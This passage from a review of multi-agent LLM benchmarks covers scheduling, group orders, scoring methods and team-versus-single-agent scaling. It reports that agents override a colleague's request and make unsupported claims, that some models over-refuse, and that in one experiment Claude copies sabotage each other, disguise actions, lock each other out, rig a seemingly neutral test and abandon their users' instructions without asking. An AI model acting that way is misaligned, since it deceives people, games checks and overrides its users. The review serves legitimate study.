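The patients that the Opus 5 teams missed support this. Even when the facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the relevant information by the end of the run in 80% of these cases. In 57%, the agent handling the patient had that information when it last acted. Most of these patients got an appointment on a later day, because the agents looked further ahead in the calendar instead of moving a routine patient. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered an alternative, such as a place on the waiting list or advice on self-care. Missing information was also a bigger obstacle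 for Sonnet 5, since at least one agent had all the facts at some point in only 47% of the scattered cases it missed.

Messages between agents didn't help much here. Across both kinds of scenario, silent teams did at least as well as peer-to-peer teams for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, the silent team succeeded in 81.0% of cases and the peer-to-peer team in 69.5%. Silent agents can still read the notes that other agents add to a patient's record. Sending a message also ends an agent's turn, which may delay a booking.

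GPT-5.6-terra did slightly worse without messages, at 63.4% against 66.6% with them. Its silent agents also often stopped responding. The scaffold retires an agent after five empty replies in a row, and this happened in 118 of the model's 120 silent runs.

### Orders and bookings for a group

In the third environment, 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip. One of them has made a particular request, and the run succeeds if the final order or booking respects it.

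For example, four colleagues are ordering dinner on a shared budget of $92. One of them, Darius, has coeliac disease and likes a restaurant's certified gluten-free dishes, but he has left a note asking the team not to spend the budget on them. Two ordinary gluten-free sides are enough for him, and he would rather the others ate properly. An order that follows his note costs $91.90, so there is almost no room for a mistake.

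Opus 5 coordinators respected the request in 88% of runs and peer-to-peer teams in 44%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%. The two GPT models also did worse in teams, and silent teams rarely succeeded with any of the four models. (Qwen3.8-max did not take part.)

The messages often arrived too late. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request or served the person who made it. But the request was in that agent's record when it ordered in only 47–67% of those runs. Teams respected the request 56–68% of the time when it was in the record, compared with 19–36% when it wasn't.

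The scaffold partly causes this. It delivers a message only after the receiving agent finishes its current turn, so an agent can assemble an order and pay for it while Darius's request waits unread. Agents can look up their past messages with a tool, but they don't have to do so before paying.

Agents also changed each other's orders. An override is an edit that goes against the special request, such as putting an expensive certified dish back in Darius's order. At least one override occurred in 65% of team runs with GPT-5.6-sol, 72% with Opus 5, 74% with Sonnet 5 and 77% with GPT-5.6-terra. In 45% of the Opus 5 runs with an override, the order was right again by checkout.

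Unsupported claims were also common. An agent might tell the others that its user dislikes fish without having any information about this. Opus 5, as the judge, found at least one such claim in 58% of runs by Opus 5 teams and 53% of runs by Sonnet 5 teams. The researchers didn't compare these verdicts with human judgments or use the judge on the GPT models' runs. They also didn't establish that overrides or unsupported claims caused the lower scores.

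These results make it hard to describe a model's behavior with one label. Opus 5 agents never took over a colleague's job in the budget environment, and in the clinic they were so reluctant to move routine patients that urgent patients missed their deadlines. But they overrode a special request in most group orders.

### Why the remedies don't carry over

Paliskara and colleagues tested fixes for the problems in each environment, using only the two Claude models. For the shared budget, they added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that decides how to divide the tokens. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version helped at every team size, by 13 to 57 points. This makes sense if the main problem is that no agent takes responsibility for setting priorities.

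With four or eight users, a lead with instructions to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator. But the comparison isn't fair, because every lead had instructions to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the lead's instructions might do just as well.

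A lead was less useful in the merge queue environment, which has only three scenarios. Four developers each want a bug fix added to the same software before a deadline. Each fix has to pass automated tests, which can run on only one or two machines. Averaged over the three scenarios, Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the best possible value and Sonnet 5 teams 78%, compared with 92% and 93% for coordinators. In the hardest scenario, testing all four fixes takes 130 minutes on a single machine but only 105 minutes are available, so the best plan is to drop the least important fix.

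The table shows the percentage of the best possible value that each arrangement delivered in this scenario.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Peer-to-peer team | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team knows the order of priority | 97 | 67 |
| Team knows the order, and the last fix gives way | 83 | 95 |
| Team with a lead, and everyone knows the order | 45 | 67 |
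| Same, and the lead drops the last fix at once | 95 | 96 |

Adding a lead without guidance made both teams worse. Opus 5 agents did well when they knew the order of priority, but Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to give up on the last fix. The last four rows each come from only four or five runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The coordinator didn't know the official order either, so the rows above 79% don't show that a team is better than a coordinator with the same information.

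For group orders, having a lead made almost no difference, because a lead can pay too early just as easily as any other agent. When the researchers repeated failed team runs without changing anything, 45.5% of the Opus 5 runs succeeded, which shows how much luck affects a single run. When only the lead could place the order, 47.4% succeeded.

A rule in the ordering software worked much better. It blocked each order until the agent placing it had read all its messages, which raised the success rate on the repeated runs to 73.1% for Opus 5 and from 30.3% to 62.3% for Sonnet 5. Adding notes to each person's order, and requiring each person's agent to approve it, brought the rates to 78.9% and 72.0%. But only someone who controls the software can add such rules, and agents from different companies may meet on a platform that doesn't have them.

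In the clinic, the most effective remedy was a set of written instructions. One told agents to check the chart and look for a routine appointment to move before sending an urgent patient away with an alternative. Another told them to act on information about a patient even if it came from someone else, such as Dennis's daughter. A third told them to book the patient before doing anything else. Across all 24 scenarios, the teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5.

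### Missing ability or wrong default?

Instructions can't give a model much new ability, so a rise from 70.5% to 95.3% suggests that Opus 5 agents could already do most of the work but had the wrong priorities. All three sets of instructions tested told agents to be stricter about booking, and all three brought Opus 5 to between 93.8% and 95.4%, so the rest of their content made little difference.

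The agents also had permission to move routine patients. A memo at the start of the shift instructed them to give an appointment to the sicker patient and inform the other agent afterwards, but the standing procedure warned that clinical escalation was the nurses' job. An agent that hesitated between these instructions was being cautious, and the same caution might be right in another clinic.

For Sonnet 5, passing on and using information mattered more. Its success rate was 82.9% when the instructions included looking once for a free appointment and then acting, and 91.8% when the researchers replaced that instruction with advice to act on what other callers say.

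The instructions fit these scenarios closely, even telling agents to look for a relative's record under the caller's family name. The researchers tested the instructions on the same 24 scenarios they had used to study the failures, so the improvement might be smaller in a new clinic. The coordinator scored 84.3% with Opus 5 without receiving the instructions, so that score is not an upper limit that the team has passed.

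The group orders are harder to explain as a wrong default, because agents often broke an explicit rule. In a further test, the researchers gave every agent house rules, including one against changing another person's items without approval from that person's agent. With these rules, Opus 5 teams respected the special request in 58% of runs, up from 44%, and Sonnet 5 teams in 61%, up from 37%. Both rates remained well below their coordinators' rates. Overrides still occurred in 73% of Opus 5 runs, and more than 90% of the override edits to another person's items came before any message from that person's agent.

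A wrong default can harm someone who relies on an agent as much as a missing ability can. The clinic's instructions work because the researchers had already found out how the agents fail, which most users won't have done.

### Privacy and loyalty

The coordinator's advantage comes partly from seeing everything, including each person's notes on food and health in the group orders. Many people wouldn't let an agent that also works for their colleagues read such notes. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* adds that such an agent has to keep each user's private information separate and deal with users who have different roles and conflicting aims.

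*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents give away when there is no coordinator. Five agents each keep one person's private calendar, and they have to schedule five meetings, one after another, with three participants each. A meeting may require somebody to move an errand, and some errands are more disruptive to move than others. The agents run on different models, so each score depends partly on which models the other agents use.

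The benchmark measures leakage by asking each agent, after every round, how likely it thinks it is that each slot in another person's calendar is taken. It adds up

|b₁ − 0.5| + |b₂ − 0.5| + …,

where each b is the agent's estimate for one slot and 0.5 means that it has no idea. An estimate that moves from 0.5 to 0.9 for a slot that really is taken adds 0.4. Moves in the wrong direction don't count. The table shows results for the tasks in which errands differ in cost.

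| Model | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 4.6 |

The models that scheduled the most meetings also leaked the most, and the two rankings are almost the same. But Zou and colleagues point out that an agent that never says which errands are burdensome to move withholds information the others need to share the burden fairly. GPT-5.4 Mini leaked little but caused by far the most avoidable burden. Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and caused the least, so an agent doesn't have to reveal a lot to avoid it. However, this burden is measured only for meetings that the agents managed to schedule, so a model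 that fails on the difficult ones looks better than it should.

An agent may also have to resist pressure from someone other than its user. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on 75 conversations in which the agent acts for one person while talking to another whose interests may differ. The models fell into two groups, with harm rates of at most 20% in one and between 53.6% and 75.3% in the other. The group with lower harm rates turned down attempts to exploit the agent and still carried out its user's legitimate requests. The other group refused too broadly, which also fails the user.

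### Incompatible goals

MAMUBench allows for a compromise, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which no outcome satisfies everybody. Three copies of the same Claude model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. The company based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

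With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some when all three accepted a truce.

The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

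Some of the truces counted in the 98% came only after one agent had won by force. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, the winner later gave the others their access back. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily cooperate better and can take forceful action faster. The experiment included only Claude models, always in groups of identical copies, so it can't show how a Claude agent would treat one from another company.

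A truce isn't always what the users would want, either. In many runs the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide, which is probably the best available result. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they agreed to a contest over which language performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions without consulting those users.

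## How is the quality of collaboration scored?

Counting truces shows how a conflict ended, but not how the agents behaved during it. Success rates have the same limitation. If three agents in a game have to make a wooden staff, one could chop the wood, carve the sticks and assemble the staff while the other two chat, and the team would still pass. Idle agents are a realistic concern, because when 16 agents shared a computing budget, most GPT-5.6-sol and Sonnet 5 agents never acted.

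*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) adds that any system can raise its success rate by using enough computing power, so a higher rate may not come from better teamwork. Several benchmarks therefore include process measures, which score what the agents did during the task.

### Milestones and ratings in MultiAgentBench

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested teams on six kinds of task. In four, the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building in Minecraft, finding the fault in a database, or writing software. The other two are Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to find the werewolves among them, and bargaining over a product.

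Each task has a list of milestones. A language model follows the run and records which milestones the team has reached and which agents contributed to each. The milestone score is

(n₁ + n₂ + … ) / (N × M),

where N is the number of agents, M is the number of milestones, and each n is the number of milestones that one agent contributed to. If three agents all contribute to all four milestones, the team scores 12/12 = 1. If one agent reaches all four alone, the team scores 4/12 = 0.33. But a team that divides the milestones, with two for one agent and one for each of the others, also scores (2 + 1 + 1)/12 = 0.33. The average can't distinguish a sensible division of labour from one agent doing everything, so the agents' individual scores are needed as well.

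The milestone score also puts larger teams at a disadvantage. When every milestone has only one contributor, a single agent that reaches them all scores 1, while a team of seven that reaches them all scores 0.14. Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as they increased the number of agents on research tasks from one to seven. They attributed this to the greater complexity of collaboration, but some of the fall may come only from how the score is calculated.

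A separate coordination score is based on a language model's ratings of planning and communication, each from 1 to 5. The planning rating depends on whether the agents have clear tasks and roles and a reasonable share of the work. The communication rating depends on whether messages are clear, suit the agents' roles and help complete the task. The coordination score is the average of the two ratings, multiplied by 20 in the results, so a 4 for planning and a 3 for communication give 70.

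The researchers also compared four ways of connecting the agents:

- In a star, one planner gives every agent its work.
- In a tree, the top planner delegates to other planners, who direct the agents below them.
- In a chain, each agent passes its decision to the next.
- In a graph, the agents talk to each other directly.

In a comparison limited to research tasks, the graph layout did best overall, and the star layout had a similar task score. The tree layout did worst and used a lot of tokens. A different layout might be better for other tasks, such as writing software.

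The main results are from early 2025, and all five models are now well out of date. The table shows each model's average across the six kinds of task, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Task score | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 57.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.9 | 67.4 |

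GPT-4o-mini had the best average task score but came fourth on coordination. GPT-3.5 Turbo came last on the tasks and first on coordination. The same model led on both scores in only two of the six kinds of task, bargaining and Werewolf, although the paper reports three.

The two scores disagreed most in Minecraft. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score there, 75, but scored only 0.21 out of 100 for what it built, because fewer than half of its tool calls could run. The coordination score may still be accurate, since agents can plan well together and be unable to place a block, but it can't replace a measure of whether the team gets anything done.

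### Reference actions in Collab-Overcooked

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores the process without using a language model as a judge. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work in a divided kitchen. Alice has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender, while Bob has the pot, the oven and the place to deliver the food. They can pass things only over a counter, and only Bob has the recipe, so neither can do the job alone.

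For each of 30 recipes, the researchers wrote out the best sequence of actions for each agent, or several sequences if the order could vary. They compare an agent's actions with the sequence that fits best:

score = (1 + β²)d / (m + β²n)

Here m is the number of steps in the reference sequence, n is the number of actions the agent took, and d is the number of reference steps it completed in order, counting from the first. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.95, determines how much the score drops for unnecessary actions.

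For example, Alice has to fetch tofu, put it on the chopping board, chop it, pick up the chopped tofu and put it on the counter. She does the first three steps correctly but then picks up an egg and puts it on the counter. With d = 3 and m = n = 5, she scores 0.6. ROUGE-L, a common measure of how closely two sequences match, would give her 0.8, because "put it on the counter" matches the reference even though she is holding the wrong food.

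The pair's progress score is the average of the two agents' scores. Two other scores measure starting a collaboration and responding to one separately. The initiating score is the share of required collaborations in which an agent asks for something that would move its partner's work forward. The responding score is the share in which the partner then does something that moves the work forward. For example, if a recipe needs five collaborations, and Bob makes a useful request in three and Alice takes useful action in four, the initiating score is 0.6 and the responding score is 0.8.

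Alice can score higher than Bob because she can correct his mistakes. In one run, Bob asked her to cut a pumpkin but forgot to ask her to put it on the chopping board first. She added the missing step. In another run, Bob's request was correct, but Alice tried to take the ingredient from the "dispenser" instead of the "ingredient_dispenser". This invalid action counts as a failed response, although she had understood what he wanted.

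Most of the 11 models were better at responding than initiating. All of them did worse as the recipes got harder. The best, DeepSeek-R1, served every dish at the easiest level but only 30% at the hardest.

Sun and colleagues also tested five pairs of people, a comparison that the maze benchmark and CooperBench lack. The pairs completed 90% of the hardest tasks, with only ten seconds to talk and choose each action. They could speak aloud, which is quicker than typing, but the result suggests that dividing the kitchen doesn't by itself make the tasks very hard.

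The separate scores helped explain why agents fail. Requests became less reliable later in a recipe, and rewriting the recipe with one line for each action didn't stop the decline. But when later steps were moved to the start, agents handled them about as well as the original first step. Much of the problem was therefore a step's position in the recipe rather than its difficulty.

### Tracing causes in AgentWorld

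*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. The agents have different skills and starting places, and they can learn what the others are doing only from chat messages and what they see nearby. Each agent takes one action per round, and the limit is between 25 and 55 rounds, depending on the task.

The main process measure is the share of the team's actions that helped to cause the outcome:

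contribution = actions that contributed / all actions

To calculate the contribution score, a language model starts a list with the action that achieved the goal. It then works backwards through the run, round by round, adding each action that it judges helped make a later action on the list possible. Messages count as actions. If the team fails, its score is zero.

In one task, a wizard needs five sticks and a bead to make a magic staff. A lumberjack gives logs to a woodworker and the wizard, who can turn them into sticks. In one successful run, 12 of the 27 actions contributed, for a score of 44%.

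This score can also fail to show that one agent did all the useful work. If three agents take ten actions each and ten of the 30 actions are useful, the team scores 33% whether one agent took all the useful actions or all three took some. The researchers therefore also define the score for each agent. In the first case the agents would score 100%, 0% and 0%, and in the second perhaps 40%, 30% and 30%.

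Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four main models, solved 52.0% of the 100 main tasks. The table includes an additional model, Muse-Glimmer-30B.

| Model | Tasks solved | Contribution, all tasks | Contribution, solved tasks | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.32 | 0.61 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.29 | 0.65 | 27 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 38% | 0.13 | 0.34 | 14 |
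| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 44 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.13 | 0.63 | 8 |

(For Muse-Glimmer and DeepSeek, the figures for solved tasks come from dividing the contribution over all tasks by the success rate.)

Shu and colleagues count every action in a failed run as useless, including those that brought the team close to its goal. This makes their conclusion that less than a third of actions contribute, even with the best model, misleading. When Gemini teams succeeded, about 61% of their actions contributed.

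Across all tasks, the four main models rank in the same order by contribution as by success, largely because failures score zero on both. When only solved tasks count, Claude Haiku 4.5 comes first and DeepSeek rises from last place to second. This doesn't show that DeepSeek collaborates well, because the few tasks it solved may have been easy ones with less room for wasted effort. A fairer test would compare the models on tasks they all solved.

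Even with the failures included, some models rank differently by contribution score than by tasks solved. Muse-Glimmer solved slightly more tasks than GPT-5 Mini but had a much lower contribution score. On 100 harder variants of the tasks, GPT-5 Mini had a higher contribution score than Gemini (0.145 against 0.113) but solved fewer of them (21% against 24%).

The tracing seems fairly reliable. A human annotator agreed with the language model on 69 of 84 actions, and the four main models ranked in the same order under three different judges. The score is harder to interpret. The judge has instructions to count anything even somewhat helpful, which raises the score, but an agent may get no credit for a sensible precaution, such as guarding the blacksmith against a monster that never comes.

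The number of messages is a poor measure of teamwork here. GPT-5 Mini sent the most but came third of the four main models. Gemini sent a quarter as many, and some were useless, such as a request for sticks after the wizard had already finished the staff. Messages still mattered, though. Gemini teams that couldn't send any solved 22.9% of tasks, less than the 28.6% solved by a single agent playing every role.

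AgentWorld also gives partial credit for checkpoints, such as collecting three of five logs. Gemini teams earned 71.5% of this credit on average, well above their success rate of 52.0%. Shu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that agents start well but fail to coordinate at a late stage. *Silo-Bench* (2026) uses a similar gap to measure how much performance agents lose in combining information they have already exchanged. However, a gap appears in any task with several parts. If a task has five checkpoints and a team has an independent 90% chance of reaching each, it will earn 90% of the partial credit on average but finish only 59% of the time, even though it is no weaker at the last checkpoint than at the first.

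### Do the measures respond as theory predicts?

One way to test a measure of teamwork is to make teamwork easier or harder and see whether the measure changes in the expected direction. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with four tasks from classic experiments on human teams. Agents trade shapes to fill orders, choose between private investments and a shared fund, pick a candidate when each knows different facts, or guide a partner along a route on a map.

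The researchers limited the agents' messages, let them see more of each other's progress, or changed the size of the team. They tested each of four models with ordinary instructions and again with instructions that included advice from theories of human teamwork, which gives eight combinations for each condition.

In the investment task, the cooperation rate is the share of investments that go to the shared fund. If agents make 30 investments and put 12 of them in the fund, the rate is 40%. Limiting communication should lower the rate, and it did in five of the eight combinations. The rate stayed at zero in two others and rose from 57% to 83% in the last, Qwen3.6 with the teamwork advice.

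In the map task, communication efficiency is the progress along the route per message. It fell in seven of eight combinations when messages were limited to six words. But a six-word message can convey less than a longer one, so efficiency could fall even if the partners worked together just as well. The routes became more accurate in five of the eight combinations.

In the trading task, agents accepted a larger share of offers in seven of eight combinations when they could see each other's progress, which fits the theory. But acceptance also rose in six of eight when agents could send messages less often. It's hard to know what a higher acceptance rate means if it rises both when teamwork gets easier and when it gets harder.

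Chen and colleagues also asked agents after every action how they saw the situation, and recorded how confident they said they were that their partners understood it the same way. When the investment task had nine agents instead of three, all four models with the teamwork advice cooperated less, but their confidence stayed the same or rose. That confidence may have been justified, because in one failed run the agents had openly agreed that everyone would invest privately. They understood each other well but still did badly as a group.

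These results may depend on very few runs. In the candidate task, three agents vote, and every accuracy score is 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%, as it would be after a single run. The broad patterns are therefore more informative than any one model's score.

### Good alternatives, polite talk and arbitrary weights

Scoring against a reference sequence can penalise an agent for doing the right things in a different order. In Collab-Overcooked, Alice's sequence for baked pumpkin soup has seven steps: five to prepare the pumpkin and put it on the counter, then two to fetch a dish and put it there too. If she brings the dish first, Bob can still make and serve the soup, perhaps slightly later, but only five of her seven steps match the reference in order, so her score falls to 0.71. Sun and colleagues think they could list all the good sequences for their simple recipes, but accept that this would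 be hard in a more complex environment.

Language-model ratings allow for more variety but can miss real differences. Zhu and colleagues compared the language model's ratings with human annotators' ratings only for Werewolf. The annotators gave GPT-4o-mini 3.61 for communication and Llama 3.1 8B 2.62, while the language model gave both 3.00. *TeamBench* (2026), which gives agents separate roles, found that LLM agents often failed at checking a team's work. It warns that this matters for benchmarks such as MultiAgentBench, in which a language model marks the milestones.

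Such a grader may also reward polite conversation. In the candidate task, Chen and colleagues saw agents respond to advice about teamwork by being polite and agreeing early instead of asking each other for missing facts. A grader could rate a transcript like that as clear and cooperative. MultiAgentBench's communication grader is given the results of the task, which might prevent this error but also means that its rating is no longer independent of success.

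Good collaboration may consist of several distinct qualities that a single score can't capture. *CoCoBench* (2026) measures four parts of coordination: dividing up tasks, doing things in the right order, avoiding interference with each other, and handing things over. Across 897 runs with GPT-5.6-sol, these scores were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. The correlations may be low partly because many runs gave little opportunity to show all four.

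Someone also has to choose the weights for any combined score. In Werewolf, for example, villagers earn 2 points for voting out a werewolf and lose 0.1 for each vote against a fellow villager. Zhu and colleagues did check the total against the results and found that villagers who finished with about 5 points more than the werewolves nearly always won, while those who finished behind usually lost.

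The choice of weights can decide which team scores higher. For example, two pairs of agents might play Collab-Overcooked with a five-step reference sequence for each agent. In the first pair, both agents complete all five steps but take seven actions each. In the second pair, both complete the first four steps without wasting any actions and then stop, so no food is served.

| Pair | Dish served | Progress score with β = 0.95 | Progress score with β = 0.25 |
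|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Second | No | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With the benchmark's setting of β = 0.95, the pair that served nothing gets the higher progress score. A lower β makes wasted actions matter less and gives the other pair the higher score.

Something similar happens in the real results. On recipes at the fourth of the six levels, GPT-4o served 34% of the dishes and Llama 3.1 70B about 6%, but their progress scores were almost the same, at 44.4 and 45.0. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest progress score of the three, 50.0, but served only 22%. A developer choosing a model to run this kitchen should go by the dishes served, and use the process scores to work out what to fix.

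## When does a team do better than a single agent?

Pairs of agents passed little more than half as many CooperBench tasks as single agents did, and in MAMUBench a coordinator usually beat a team. But other studies from 2026 report large gains from teams, including on a game that single agents never solved.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Teams tend to do better than a single agent when a job splits into separate parts, or when agents can check each other's progress and build on it. They tend to do worse when each step depends on the last, or when one agent already does the job well. The results also depend on whether researchers compare the team with one agent, with one agent given the whole team's budget, or with the best of several agents working separately.

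### Five ways to organise the same work

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025 as *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks. Its 260 configurations each combined a model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all configurations on the same benchmark used the same instructions and tools.

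There were four kinds of team, normally with three working agents:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and the scaffold joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an extra agent hands out the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- In a hybrid team, there is a central agent, but the others can also talk to each other.

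The table shows the average score of single agents on each benchmark and the percentage by which the best and worst kinds of team scored above or below it.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 35% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on websites) | 32% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
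| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

Across all the teams and benchmarks, the average change was a loss of 0.3%.

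The finance questions divide naturally into separate tasks. One agent can read the news about a merger, another can search the company's official filings, and a third can study the effect on its operations. A single agent has to do these tasks one at a time and often doesn't get far with any of them.

In PlanCraft, by contrast, dividing the work creates unnecessary jobs. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory.

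Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as equal, but some of their figures don't fit this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three debating agents could take 27 between them. Single agents averaged 7 turns, centralised teams 28 and hybrid teams 44. Some of the gain on the finance questions may therefore come from extra work rather than teamwork. The losses on PlanCraft are harder to explain by unequal budgets, since most teams did worse than the single agent despite taking far more turns.

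### Why a strong solo score predicts a smaller gain

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a configuration's score from several measurements. These include the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's score on the same task. The most relevant part is

predicted score = … + 0.250P + 0.040N − 0.236PN + …

Here P is the single agent's score and N is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. Both are on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Raising N by 1 changes the prediction by 0.040 − 0.236P, if the other terms stay the same. The change is +0.276 when the single agent does badly (P = −1) and −0.196 when it does well (P = 1). It is zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a single-agent score of about 45%.

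This makes sense because a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, while a team still has to put effort into exchanging messages and combining its work. But the evidence for the 45% threshold is weaker than it looks.

The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, so they are not independent evidence. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term PN was no longer statistically significant (its p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105). The single agent's score on its own remained significant, and they take this as confirmation of the threshold. But its coefficient is positive, so it mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for teams. A term that combines the single agent's score with a measure of how errors spread through a team gives better support, and it also remained significant (p = 0.030).

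On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%). The published scores give this result if the single agent is always compared with the best of the four kinds of team. Each test had only 20 tasks, so the best of four teams will often beat a low solo score by luck. For example, GPT-5-nano scored 25% alone on Terminal-Bench and 20%, 20%, 25% and 30% in teams, and the 30% makes this count as a gain. Three of the six models below the threshold on Terminal-Bench had a lower average score across the four teams than they had alone.

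The full formula explains about 37% of the variation in scores it was not fitted to. A much simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back from the fitting, but for three newer models it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best on BrowseComp-Plus. Kim and colleagues now call the threshold a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal law.

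### How the model families differed

All three model families gained from centralised teams on the finance questions. Google's models rose from 28% to 74%, Anthropic's from 28% to 64% and OpenAI's from 47% to 79%. The three team scores average 72%, but the paper's average for the same nine models is 63%, so some of these figures may describe a family's best model. On PlanCraft, Anthropic's models lost the most, falling from 68% alone to 31% in hybrid teams. Google's lost the least, about a quarter of their solo score.

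Kim and colleagues don't establish why the families differ. Two possible reasons are differences in how well the models follow instructions and how they use long records. They also didn't tailor the prompts to each family, so different prompts might change how the families rank.

The three newer models can be compared more directly because they have the same score on an index of general ability. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The models scored within 2 points of each other in their best teams, so testing them only as single agents would have exaggerated the differences between them.

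Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models from the same family in centralised teams. In all three families, a weak central agent with strong workers did slightly better than a strong central agent with weak workers. The differences were only 2 to 5 points on 100 tasks, so they are only weak evidence for spending more on the workers than on the central agent.

### Building on each other's progress

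Dividing the job was the problem in PlanCraft. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) instead gave every agent the same complete task and a shared folder for recording results, failures and working solutions. They told each agent to try a different approach and to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls by playing, and what it learns on one level helps with the next. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solves fewer than 1% of these games alone, though newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve them easily. A team succeeds if any of its agents clears every level. The table gives the average success rate over 25 games.

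| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the agents working separately | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Communicating team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Separate agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

A team of three therefore performed as well as about 4 times as many separate agents, and a team of five as well as 6 to 7 times as many. Park and colleagues summarise this as k communicating agents matching about 4k independent ones. The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of separate agents, but the larger groups of separate agents that matched their performance used 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams.

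The exact multiples depend heavily on a few games. Two games accounted for 33 of the 40 successes by teams of five. On one of them, LP85, teams succeeded 65% of the time, while a single agent failed in all 64 attempts. The figure of 33 separate agents depends partly on two other games, each of which a single agent solved once in 64 attempts. If either of those runs had failed, matching the team would have taken all 64 agents. Communicating has a clear advantage, but the size of that advantage could easily be quite different with another set of games.

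A simple model shows how sharing can help even when a task can't be divided. Suppose a task needs several breakthroughs in a row, and X with subscripts i and j is the time agent i takes to find breakthrough j. Then

time for separate agents = the smallest, over all agents, of (Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + …)

time for a team = (smallest Xᵢ₁) + (smallest Xᵢ₂) + …

For example, agent A needs one hour for the first breakthrough and five for the second, while agent B needs four hours for the first and two for the second. Working separately, each finishes after six hours. If they share what they find, A makes the first breakthrough after one hour and B makes the second two hours later, so they finish in three. The gain disappears if both agents follow the same idea, because they then search like a single agent.

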